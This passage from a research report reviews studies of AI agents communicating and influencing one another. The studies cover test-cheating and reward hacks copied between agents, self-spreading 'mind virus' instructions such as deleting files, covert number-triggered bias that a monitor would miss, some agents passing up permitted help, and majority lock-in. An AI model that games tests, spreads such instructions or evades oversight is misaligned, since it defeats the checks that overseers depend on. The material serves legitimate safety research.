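AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to avoid this use of the internet, so the agents did not have to escape a sandbox to leave a message. A mistake in the prompt also led agents in some runs to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed. Anderson reasonably calls the case less egregious than OpenAI's. The case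 suggests that kinds of training other than OpenAI's can also produce agents willing to contact others, but the evidence comes from a small number of runs.

### A controlled test

None of these cases has an isolation baseline, but Eichhorn and colleagues built their experiment around one. In each run, five agents, all copies of the same model, worked at the same time in private workspaces without internet access. Each agent had to write a program that predicted the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions.

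Each function took six numbers and returned one. Only three of the six affected the result, and the agents did not know which. An agent could learn about a function only by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs, which it could do eight times per function in the main experiment. Eight points are very few for a curved function of six variables. But all five agents had the same eight functions, so they could get 40 points for each one by choosing different inputs and sharing the results.

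Eichhorn and colleagues gave each agent an ID and told it that its objective was the mean score across its own tasks. In the version with a board, they added one sentence saying that a shared message board was available and naming the tools for reading and posting. They did not describe the other agents, ask the agents to cooperate, or tell them that the functions were the same. In the isolation baseline, they left out the added sentence and the tools.

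After a run, they tested each program on 4,096 inputs per function that the agents had not seen. They squared the difference between each prediction and the true output, took the average to get the mean squared error (MSE), and converted it to a score:

score = 1 / (1 + MSE)

A perfect program scores 1. Eichhorn and colleagues scaled the functions so that their outputs had a mean of about zero and a variance of about one. A program that always answers zero therefore has an MSE of about 1 and scores about 0.5, which serves as the baseline.

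The table gives averages over ten runs per model, sorted from the model that communicated most to the one that communicated least. The last column is the change in score when the agents had a board.

| Model | Score in isolation | Messages per run | Change with a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.11 |
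| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 8.2 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | 7.1 | +0.02 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | 6.9 | +0.01 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.615 | 4.6 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.502 | 1.1 | +0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.504 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.527 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.443 | 0 | +0.01 |

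Nine of the 13 models posted at least sometimes, including at least one from each of the five developers. Only Argon, Sol and Astra gained much from it. Argon's score rose from 0.629 to 0.943. If its error had been equal on every function, its MSE would have fallen from about 0.59 to about 0.06.

In the newsletter *Import AI 472*, Clark predicts that agents will increasingly create their own ways to communicate as models become more capable. OpenAI's models fit this prediction well, since the ones that scored higher in isolation also posted more. The pattern is weaker across developers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about as well in isolation as GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro but never posted, and Argon scored only slightly higher than Fable but sent six times as many messages. Differences in how developers train their models are a likely explanation, though the experiment cannot identify them.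 It also ran every model at low reasoning effort, which may affect some models more than others.

### Talking and listening

The number of messages is a poor guide to how much the agents helped each other. Fable's agents sent nearly one message each, but in most runs they checked an empty board, solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end, when it could hardly help anyone. Eichhorn and colleagues sorted the messages by purpose and found that 92% of the units in Fable's messages were assertions, mostly reports of results, and none were requests for information or answers to another agent's request.

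Sol and Astra agents asked for data and promised to share their own. One Astra agent used up its queries, collected the observations of three others, and fitted its final program to the combined data. Argon agents more often gave instructions. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others to "HOLD" their queries until it had some early results, and the agents then tried complementary inputs. Astra agents working on the same functions didn't share results until they had used seven of their eight queries, which left little to plan. Agents on the July board had also used the word "HOLD".

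Argon's early planning could explain why it gained three times as much as Astra with fewer messages. The evidence for this is fairly thin because it comes from a few runs that the researchers read closely and from labels that GPT-6 Astra assigned and no human independently checked. Eichhorn and colleagues also recorded what agents posted and read, but they didn't systematically record whether agents used it.

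### When agents turn to each other

Researchers have found that people and other animals rely more on social learning, which means learning from others instead of by trial and error, when learning alone is difficult or risky. Social learning is also more useful when others face the same problem. Eichhorn and colleagues used this work to predict that agents would communicate more when they had fewer queries, provided the others had something to offer, and more when their tasks overlapped. To test this, they gave five models 4, 8, 16 or 32 queries per function and varied whether the agents had none, half or all of their functions in common.

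Luna never posted. The other four models posted more on average when the agents shared functions. The increase was statistically clear for Astra and, mainly at 8 and 16 queries, for Sol. It could have been chance for Terra and Fable.

The prediction about queries was less accurate. Terra and Fable posted most when they had few queries, as expected. Sol and Astra posted most with 8 or 16 queries and less with 4, even though agents with 4 needed help most. One problem is that when everyone has fewer queries, the other agents also have less to share. Sol and Astra agents with 4 queries did ask for help, but they often asked for general advice and rarely noticed that they had the same functions. With 32 queries, some agents decided that they had enough data.

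Sharing functions had little effect on whether agents made contact. With 16 queries, Sol's agents posted between three and four messages per run before any of them had read another's message, whether or not they shared functions. After that, they posted about 32 more messages if they shared all their functions and about 8 more if they shared none. In one run without shared functions, an agent answered a proposal to pool data by reporting that its values did not match, and it never posted again.

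The incidents fit this picture. The agent that started the busiest July board had an impossible task, and agents with the same task looked for each other. The wiki agents had about a minute to answer questions that others may already have answered. AISI's challenge was very hard. But the match with human behaviour does not show that agents have anything like human social instincts, because agents that were only trying to get a high score would also ask for help when stuck and stop asking when it was useless. The match is more useful as a practical guide, because tests that give many agents the same very difficult task give them the most reason to look for each other.

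### A note from an agent that did not exist

The July agents had no messaging tool, so Eichhorn and colleagues also tried the experiment without the message board. They placed a single text file in a folder that all five agents could read from and write to. In the file, a fictitious "Agent 006" asked the others to post their data so that they could look for matching functions. The instructions mentioned neither the folder nor any other agents.

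With four or eight queries per function, every group of Sol or Astra agents wrote messages and saved them as ordinary files. Terra wrote fewer, and Fable rarely wrote any. Luna wrote none, although 149 of its 150 agents found the note. Some Fable agents reasoned that the request was irrelevant to their task or possibly untrustworthy, and others saw no benefit to their own score. As with the board, all four models that wrote messages wrote fewer when they had 32 queries.

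The agents needed no initiative to find the note, because their instructions told them to explore the whole workspace and read what was there. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate. This is an important difference from July, when several agents independently thought of leaving the first message. The experiment shows that some models will readily answer an invitation, but not that they will send the first one without a tool for it. With tens of thousands of agents running, as in July, a board could start even if very few of them thought to leave a first message.

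### Readiness and misalignment

Eichhorn and colleagues' agents were not misaligned in the broad sense of acting against their developers' intentions, because the researchers offered them a board and did not forbid its use. The agents did not reward hack either. The score measured accuracy on new inputs, and Argon's agents scored higher because their programs were better.

The closest thing to a rule against sharing was a statement that agents could not transfer their allowance of queries. Some Fable agents gave their allowance as a reason to ignore the note. That was a cautious reading, since sharing the result of a query does not give anyone else another query. But someone testing what a single agent can do with eight queries would have good reason to forbid sharing. The same messages would then break a rule, and the scores would no longer measure what a single agent can do.

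The three Claude models that never posted in this experiment passed up help they were free to use. They had no rule against posting to obey, so their silence is not a sign of good alignment. It is also weak evidence about Anthropic's other models, since Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the misbehaviour in AISI's tests.

The experiment also left out much of what makes real boards risky. Every group was five copies of one model, so the results can't show whether a silent model would answer a more talkative one. Posting had no penalty, and no agent had a reason to lie. Most importantly, Eichhorn and colleagues did not test agents whose instructions prohibited communication, or who had to get around a restriction to reach each other. Such a test would show whether the models that talk most when allowed to are also the ones that talk when forbidden.

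## Does cheating spread from one agent to another?

Eichhorn and colleagues' agents shared honest measurements, but Vaid put cheats on the shared record. In 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, cheating spread among five of the models, sometimes to every agent that saw it. Researchers have had much less success spreading misaligned ideas, so the answer depends on what is spreading and how the next agent comes across it.

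### Copying a teammate's cheat

Vaid told agents not to tamper with the tests or tailor code to them. These rules also covered the faulty test, which correct code always failed. Agents that could not finish within the rules were told to write "ABORT" and explain why. An agent could therefore stay honest by reporting the fault or by submitting correct code that failed. Vaid counted code as a cheat if it passed the faulty test by forbidden means. A program flagged likely cases, and language models then read the flagged code without being told what each agent had seen.

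Some teams worked live, so their record contained their members' actual submissions. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap probably overstates the effect of exposure, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead its teammates to cheat too.

To get round this, Vaid took a real cheat from the live teams, put it in the record and changed one feature at a time. Vaid usually tested each version on 84 new agents, six for each of 14 problems. The agents were all copies of the same model working on the same problems, so any difference between versions larger than chance had to come from the record. The table shows how many agents cheated as Vaid raised the number of teammates with an accepted cheat.

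| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna cheated 44% of the time even when no other agent had, probably because the team instructions included a sentence about code being accepted. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated at the same rate. GPT-4.1 is a clearer case of contagion, since its cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% when the record contained one cheat.

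Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It was the only commercial model in the study not made by OpenAI. Luna accounted for 80% of the agents and 14 of the 17 experiments. The results are strong evidence about Luna and fairly good evidence about OpenAI's other models, but they don't support a general rate for AI agents.

### Why rejecting a cheat did not stop it

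An accepted cheat gives the next agent both working code and a sign that the group tolerates cheating. Vaid separated these two influences by labeling the same code as accepted, labeling it as rejected, or leaving it unlabeled. Agents were far more likely to copy the code when it was labeled accepted. Many gave the acceptance as their reason, much as some agents in the Hugging Face attack cited "peers doing it".

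Most agents copied a cheat even when told it had been rejected. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw those cheats, 34% cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Agents could tell from the rejection that the cheat was unwelcome, but they could still read its code in the record and run the visible tests to see that it worked.

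Agents may also have taken acceptance as a sign that the test was sound. When the record included a note that the test was wrong, GPT-4.1's copying rate fell from 86% to 44% and Terra's from 61% to 32%, but Luna's fell only from 95% to 81%.

Warnings from an honest teammate worked well if they came early. After a team chat message named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. When one teammate had cheated and the cheat was unlabeled, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A similar note in the record instead of the chat, above an honest agent's code, made almost no difference.

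### New tasks and larger groups

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on their next problem, even though the record for that problem was empty. Within the same conversation, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the predecessor's record had been empty. Most of the effect therefore depended on the earlier conversation still being in the agent's context. An agent that works through many tasks in one long session could keep the habit, but agents that share only a file of notes would pick up little of it.

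Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code, and 191 ordinary agents saw unlabelled submissions from six neighbours in the previous round. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of ordinary agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% three rounds later, while in those where they posted warnings, it ended at 12%. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

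Copying cannot explain all of this. Only about six agents in each network, or 3% of the ordinary agents, could see the planted cheat at first, yet 11% cheated in that round. Seeing others fail may be part of the reason. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. The comparison between 44% and 2% was not randomised, and agents with a cheating neighbour were more likely to be in a network where cheating was already common. About a third of the ordinary agents worked on a second problem and none of them cheated, so whether a cheat spreads at all can depend on the problem.

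### Cheating as an epidemic

Agents in the networks devised some cheats themselves and probably copied others. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate stages of an epidemic. In mutation, an agent starts on an unsafe course that it has not read about. In contagion, another agent reads about that course and adopts it. In recovery, an agent returns to permitted behaviour, or someone resets or isolates it. The infection consists of text in an agent's context, so the models themselves do not change.

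Suppose that an agent has a small chance p of mutating at each decision, and that all the agents together make M independent decisions. The chance of at least one mutation is

1 − (1 − p)^M

If p were one in 10,000, for example, a single decision would almost certainly be safe, but 10,000 decisions would have a 63% chance of producing at least one mutation. A test of a few hundred runs could easily miss a behaviour that a large group of agents is likely to produce.

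What happens next depends on how many agents each infected agent reaches and how readily they copy it. If it exposes others at a rate λ and recovers at a rate γ, it exposes d = λ/γ of them on average before it recovers. If each adopts the behaviour with probability q, the number of new cases per case is

R₀ = d × q

Suppose that 10 agents read each post about a cheat and 20% of them copy it. Each cheat then leads to two more on average, so cheating spreads. With only 4 readers, each cheat leads to 0.8 more on average, and the chain dies out after about five cases, including the first. Even with 10 readers, there is an 11% chance that nobody copies the first cheat.

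Wu and colleagues measured only parts of this model:

| Quantity | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of an unsafe course starting by itself | Rough stand-in: forbidden actions in 0–5% of ordinary tasks |
| q | Chance that an exposed agent adopts it | Rough stand-in: forbidden actions in 40–95% of tasks after artificial exposure |
| λ | Rate at which an infected agent exposes others | Not measured |
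| γ | Rate of recovery, reset or isolation | Not measured |
| R₀ | New cases per case | Not measured |

They also found that some public test set-ups let supposedly separate runs exchange data. This shows that contact is possible, but not that agents would discover it. They observed no chain of infection. The equations also assume that exposures are independent, although copies of one model reading the same board will often react alike.

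The percentages are also uncertain because each of the four models ran only 20 tasks, once each. A model that did no harm in ordinary tasks could still have a true rate of nearly 14%. The exposure was also much stronger than reading a post. Each agent received a harmful, unfinished job presented as its own, with a forbidden action waiting to run and the single instruction "Continue". Two of the models also received shortened versions of that history. One then took no forbidden actions, and the other took them in 5–20% of tasks, only after versions that ended with a complete action. A vague suggestion on a board may therefore spread far less easily than a finished method, which would fit Vaid's finding that agents copied working code even when it had been rejected.

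### What a board changes

A post can reach every agent on the board, while a private message reaches only one. In Wu and colleagues' model, exposure ends when the infected agent recovers, but on a board other agents can still read its post after it has recovered or shut down. Suppose four new agents read a post each day and 20% of them copy the cheat. The post leads to an average of 0.8 new cheats if someone deletes it after a day, but four if it stays up for five days. Growth slows once most agents have read the post.

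An automatic archive can also spread cheating. In a DeepMind experiment with 100 agents, described in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, cheating spread through a library that stored every accepted proof. In the simulated networks of *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), false statements from well-connected agents spread faster and further, while those from agents at the edge often stayed there. A post at the top of a listing probably has a similar advantage.

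A board also carries honest work, which can crowd out cheats. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out when this happens. They trained small models until the models learned to reward hack, then showed the models' code to other agents. They passed those agents' code to the next agents in a chain.

Suppose that a small share x of the passing solutions in circulation are hacks, and that each agent sees k solutions. Its chance of seeing a hack is about kx. If it then produces a working hack with probability θ, it adds one to the pool with probability kxθ. It adds an honest solution with probability u, its usual success rate. The share of hacks in the next round is therefore about kxθ/u, and hacking grows if

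R = kθ / u

is greater than 1. For illustration, let agents see five solutions and copy a hack 10% of the time. On easy tasks that they solve 80% of the time, R is about 0.6 and hacking fades. On hard tasks that they solve 25% of the time, R is 2 and it spreads.

Hu and colleagues' experiments broadly followed this pattern. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions diluted the hacks. On tasks that a model solved at most half the time, hacks survived in several chains after the original source was gone. One kind of hack became more common in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, and the code comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. Hard tasks are therefore risky both because they give agents a motive to look for one another and because they leave few honest solutions to compete with a hack.

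### Ideas that travelled badly

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that come with an urge to pass them on. They had a language model write and repeatedly revise such ideas, keeping the versions that spread best. Some ideas were harmless, such as devotion to whales, while others called for the supremacy of AI or of one country.

Researchers gave one member of a six-agent programming team an idea to spread. One such idea, a call for AI supremacy, spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. When the first agent could reach the team only through one intermediary, few agents took up either kind.

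In a second set-up, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting, so an idea survived only if an agent saved it in a file. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that an idea passed on with probability p spreads if each agent meets more than 1/p others, which is equivalent to the threshold R₀ = 1. Some of their tests used self-copying instructions to perform an action, such as posting an advertisement or deleting files. Agents that had saved these in their core instructions infected 55% of the agents they met, so the instructions would spread if each agent met two others. Agents that had saved them in an ordinary file infected 17%, so each would need to meet about six.

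One paragraph of warning in the agents' core instructions reduced infection almost to zero. The warning worked even against new versions of the idea that the researchers bred to overcome it, and warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to delete the idea. Ideas also spread poorly on a simulated social network for agents, because agents distrusted what they read there and unrelated posts diluted the message. They spread moderately well only when the researchers added conventional malicious software. On Moltbook, a real social network for agents, the researchers found several attempts to spread such ideas but no sign that any had been very successful.

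Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the danger is real but currently limited. Anderson suggests another reading, that it may be hard to simulate the ideas that would emerge and spread in a large group of agents. This objection is fair, because many of the test ideas were phrased in terms of consciousness and cosmic resonance, which made them easy to recognise. An agent could share a useful trick for passing a test without any such language.

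### A bias with nothing to filter

Some influences are even harder to recognise. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used the fact that a language model can associate an arbitrary number with an unrelated concept. For example, "613" made the small Qwen model they tested more likely to answer "lion" when asked for its favourite animal. They told the first of six agents in a chain to love such a number and to spread that love down the chain, and they discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

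On average across ten such numbers, the first agent named the lion about 20 times as often as it did after conversations about random numbers. The ratio was about 6 for the second agent and about 2 for the last. The effect on the last agent was statistically clear for only three of the ten animals.

They also tested whether numbers could make agents less truthful, using questions based on common misconceptions. The third agent in a chain scored 73.8% on average with numbers chosen to lower accuracy and 74.2% with numbers chosen to raise it. The model scored 78.7% with a neutral prompt and no conversation, so talking about numbers at all lowered the score far more than the choice of number did. A monitor looking for harmful messages would find none here, though the harm so far is also small. The associations differ between models, so they would probably spread less well in a group running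 on several models.

### Why the results differ

Whether a behaviour spreads depends a lot on whether an agent has to choose to pass it on. In Vaid's experiments, the software recorded every submission, so an agent spread its cheat just by handing in its work. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to choose to tell another agent. When the instructions were only in an ordinary file, the spread failed at that step in 68% of meetings, for example because the infected agent never mentioned the instructions.

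The cheat also helped agents with their assigned task, because every honest program failed and a teammate's code showed a way to pass. An ideology didn't help with programming tasks, and agents often became so absorbed in those tasks that they forgot to pass it on. Having a task can therefore make agents less susceptible to unrelated ideas but more open to a shortcut that helps them complete it.

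Warnings worked against the ideas in Papadopoulos and colleagues' study and against the unlabeled cheats in Vaid's, but mostly failed once a cheat had been accepted. No scorer had endorsed the ideas, so the warnings' success against them is weak evidence that a warning would stop a trick that other agents can see working. Copying a trick is also different from changing one's opinion to match a majority, which agents can do without gaining anything.

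The choice of model matters at least as much, and no developer's models did best in every study. When Hu and colleagues showed agents ten solutions from a source that reward hacked, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 85% of its own submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Vaid found nearly the reverse, as every OpenAI model copied cheats and Claude Opus 5.5 did not. Even in Hu and colleagues' study, when GPT-5.5 could see why its code had failed and try again, it hacked in about a quarter of the tasks it had initially failed.

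## Can agents with acceptable views settle together on a bad one?

When enough agents change their answers to match one another, a group can settle on an option that few of its members lean towards, and in some simulations it stays there after the original cause is gone. Most of these experiments used mild preferences, so they are better evidence of how groups change their answers than of how much harm results.

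### How a majority holds itself in place

De Marzo and colleagues ran groups of 50 agents, all copies of one model, on pairs of opposing opinions. At each step they picked one agent at random, showed it a list of what the other 49 supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and could not see its own previous answer. Nothing in the prompt told it to agree with anyone. In all, they tested nine models and 100 pairs, ranging from gun control to cats and dogs.

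They describe a group by its collective opinion, m. If N_A of the N agents support option A and N_B support option B,

m = (N_A − N_B) / N

The value of m is 1 when everyone supports A, 0 when the group is evenly split and −1 when everyone supports B. If 15 agents in a group of 50 support A and the other 35 support B, m is −0.4.

They then measured how often an agent chose A at each value of m. For almost every model and pair, the answers fitted the same S-shaped curve:

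P(A) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here tanh is a standard function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The agent's bias, h, is positive if the agent leans towards A. Its conformity strength is β. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it follows the majority more closely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the bias from answers that agents gave with the others' opinions in view, so h describes how an agent leans when the group is evenly split.

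Whether a bad start matters depends on how these two forces compare. With Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always ended up supporting renewable energy, even when nearly all the agents started out supporting fossil fuels. But the starting split did matter when the same model chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always settled on "gender self-identification". When only 15 of the 50 agents started with that position, some groups settled on it and others on "biological sex classification". When only five did, almost every group stayed with "biological sex classification". Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, did not lock in on that pair.

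### A toy case

Suppose β is 1.5 and h is 0.067 (both invented values). The curve then depends on tanh(0.1 + 1.5m). An agent that sees an even split picks A 55% of the time, so it slightly prefers A.

If 30% of the agents support A at the start, m is −0.4, and each agent that reconsiders picks A with a probability of about 27%. The majority for B therefore grows, which makes the next agents even less likely to pick A. If 45% support A at the start, support for A grows instead, because each agent that reconsiders picks A with a probability of about 47.5%.

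The group stops moving when agents pick A exactly as often as the group already supports it:

m = tanh(0.1 + 1.5m)

This equation has three solutions, at about 10%, 40% and 95% support for A. A group that starts above 40% ends near 95%, and one that starts below it ends near 10%, although every agent in both groups has the same slight preference for A. In a group of 50, this threshold is less sharp because a few chance draws can move the group across it.

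A stronger preference would remove the trap. De Marzo and colleagues derive the largest bias at which a group can still lock in on the wrong side:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 1.5 the limit is 0.138, which corresponds to agents that pick A about 60% of the time from an even split. Any group with a stronger preference than that recovers from any start, as the groups discussing energy did. If β is 1 or less, no group can lock in.

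The limit rises quickly with conformity. At β = 3, a group could be stuck on B when fewer than about 20% of its members supported A at the start, even if they would pick A 90% of the time when the group is evenly split. So a model that looks reliable when opinion is divided can still be vulnerable if it follows majorities closely enough.

By this measure, lock-in was possible for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the formula on 20 random pairs for each model, starting groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The groups that stayed there were mostly the ones the formula had predicted. But when they tried five versions of the prompt, the fitted numbers shifted enough that whether a given pair was vulnerable could depend on the wording, so the mechanism is more dependable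 than any list of vulnerable opinions.

### Tipping points

Agents that never change their minds can push a group out of a good state. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 of these stubborn agents to a group of 50 that supported gender self-identification. The group switched sides and did not switch back when the researchers removed the stubborn agents. On the energy question, they added 225 stubborn agents, and the group returned to supporting renewable energy as soon as those agents were gone.

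In the toy case, about eight stubborn supporters of B would switch a group of 50 from A to B. After those eight left, support for A would remain near 10%. Three stubborn supporters of A could then switch the group back, because the agents already lean toward A. De Marzo and colleagues found real pairs for which the critical share of stubborn agents was below 10%.

An agent responds to the opinions it sees, which may differ from those the group holds. De Marzo and colleagues point out that a minority could reach the tipping point by posting more than everyone else. This would be easy on a board like the one in July, where anyone could post under any handle.

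Other experiments have found more resilient groups. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had 12 agents decide whether to escalate a security alert to a human or dismiss it. The agents met in pairs, remembered only their last five meetings, and earned points for matching their partner. Some always chose to dismiss. On one borderline alert, the other agents' dismissal rate rose gradually, from 61% with two such agents in the group to 66% with four and 68% with five.

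When Magistrali and Shani put six of these agents in the group and replaced them after 5 or 30 rounds, dismissals returned to about their original level. Recovery was less steady when they removed the six without replacing them. In all four of those runs, the remaining agents later went through another period when at least three-quarters of them chose to dismiss.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Magistrali and Shani ran all their groups on Llama 3.1 8B. De Marzo and colleagues had found that this model conforms relatively weakly and locks in on fewer pairs. A group on a more conformist model might not have recovered.

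In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small models revised their confidence in a claim after hearing one other agent's, and used the measurements to simulate 10,000 agents. Raising the share of stubborn agents from none to 10% moved the average confidence by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stubborn agents mostly prevented agreement. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of runs that reached a consensus fell from 100% to zero. A small minority can thus win over a group, shift its view temporarily or only keep it from agreeing, depending on the model, the question and how the agents make contact.

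### Why the size of the group matters

Flint and colleagues used a coordination game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. The agents then see both choices and remember their last five rounds. They never see the whole group, and nobody tells them to agree as a group.

The study covers four models (GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B) and eleven pairs of words with social meaning. Running a language model for every move in a large group would be impractical, so Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in each of the 1,365 possible states of an agent with five rounds of memory. They then used these probabilities to simulate the groups. Smaller groups that used the models directly gave similar results. In the university's announcement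 of the study, Quadir says the groups ranged from two agents to a million.

In some groups, interaction exaggerated a preference the agents already had. In others, it created a strong preference where the agents had none, and in a few it reversed their preference. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more preferred "gay". Between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly identical leanings, but QwQ and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

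Reversal happens because a language model's preference depends on what it remembers. Flint and colleagues measured each agent's preference before it had played any rounds, but the group's outcome depends on how agents respond later, when their memories contain both words. An agent could slightly prefer one word at first but switch more readily to the other after seeing it a few times. In a standard version of the game, where each agent has a fixed preference, interaction can exaggerate that preference but not reverse it.

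For every model and word pair where groups could reach agreement, larger groups were more predictable. The table shows how often GPT-4o groups settled on "African" over "White", two words between which single agents had no preference.

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". A few large Llama groups never agreed. A developer who tests five agents and deploys 500 could therefore see an outcome in deployment that was rare or absent in the test. The results don't provide a general rule for how many agents to test.

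To avoid triggering the models' safety training, Flint and colleagues measured these preferences by asking each model to predict what a "Player 1" would choose. A model might show different preferences if it were choosing for itself or had a real task to do.

### Agreement by luck

Small groups can also agree without any shared preference. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) calls this memetic drift, by analogy with genetic drift, in which a gene becomes common by chance. In the paper's model, each agent holds a probability for each possible label. A randomly chosen speaker says a label drawn from its probabilities, and a listener shifts its own probabilities partway towards that label.

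An evenly divided group can settle on one label because the listener hears only the label the speaker picks. A speaker that is evenly divided between "dog" and "cat" has to say one of them, and the listener treats that word as evidence and becomes slightly more likely to say it to someone else. If agents could pass on their full probabilities, the group would stay evenly divided.

A slight bias competes with this luck. For two labels, the chance that the favoured one wins is roughly

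1 / (1 + e^(−G)), where G = wNb / a

N is the number of agents, w is the number of labels in each message, b is the bias, and a is how far a listener moves after each message. Suppose b is 0.01, so that an otherwise evenly divided agent says the favoured label 50.25% of the time, a is 0.2, and each message contains one label. In a group of eight, G is 0.4 and the favoured label wins about 60% of the time. In a group of 800, G is 40 and it practically always wins.

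Tanaka saw this pattern with GPT-4o. Groups of eight sometimes settled on "dog" and sometimes on "cat", while groups of 800 consistently settled on "cat". Other predictions held for both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, including that the number of messages needed to reach agreement grows with about the square of the group's size. Large groups are therefore predictable but slow to agree, and one that stops early may still be far from agreement.

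The model leaves out reasons and evidence, so it works best as a baseline. If eight agents agree on the cause of a bug, each may have checked it separately, or seven may have repeated one agent's guess. Tanaka rightly concludes that agreement alone does not show that a group reached its answer by reasoning.

### Consensus, camps or indifference

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) let agents give reasons, as agents usually do. They ran more than 10,000 groups, most of them with 32 agents exchanging short messages for eight rounds. The questions were competition maths problems with two possible answers, or political statements to accept or reject. Agents had different expertise or personal profiles. Each had one inbox for messages from friendly contacts and another for messages from unfriendly ones.

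To distinguish a divided group from an undecided one, El and colleagues asked each agent for its answer five times per round and averaged the results. An agent that always gave the same answer scored 1 or −1, and one that wavered scored closer to 0. They then averaged the scores across the group to see which side was ahead, and averaged the squared scores to see how firmly the agents held their views. If the first average is near zero and the second is high, the group is polarised into two camps. If both are near zero, the agents are indifferent. If both are far from zero, the group has reached consensus.

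Most groups began close to indifference. Conviction rose in every combination of model and question type, and consensus became more common each round. El and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model like De Marzo and colleagues', but with separate weights for friendly and unfriendly contacts. For GPT-4o-mini on maths problems, the weight was 3.03 for a friendly contact and 0.18 for an unfriendly one. Across all four main models, it was at least 0.99 for friendly contacts and at most 0.73 for unfriendly ones.

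Two camps can last only if something keeps them apart. Unfriendly contacts could do this if agents moved away from them about as strongly as they moved towards friends, but the positive weights mean that agents usually moved slightly towards unfriendly contacts too. Polarisation can still persist when agents hold strong, opposite views of their own, as they might if they worked for different clients.

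Groups did not always settle on the starting majority's view. With GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, the initial majority weakened into a split or lost in as many as 11–12% of groups. On maths problems these changes helped on average, since groups switched from the wrong answer to the correct one more often than the reverse. Contacts who had the correct answer were more influential, presumably because they gave better reasons. On political statements, which had no answer key, groups on three of the four models drifted towards the political right.

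El and colleagues also ran each group four times with the same agents, contacts and question, and the runs often ended in different kinds of outcome. Their model predicts the overall mix of outcomes better than it predicts any one group's outcome, so the luck that Tanaka describes could play a large part.

### From pairs of agents to a board

In the coordination game, an agent learns about the group one partner at a time, and different parts of the group can hold different views for a long time. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) describes an experiment on networks in which half the runs had three or fewer competing conventions after about 200 rounds, but only a minority of runs had settled on a single one.

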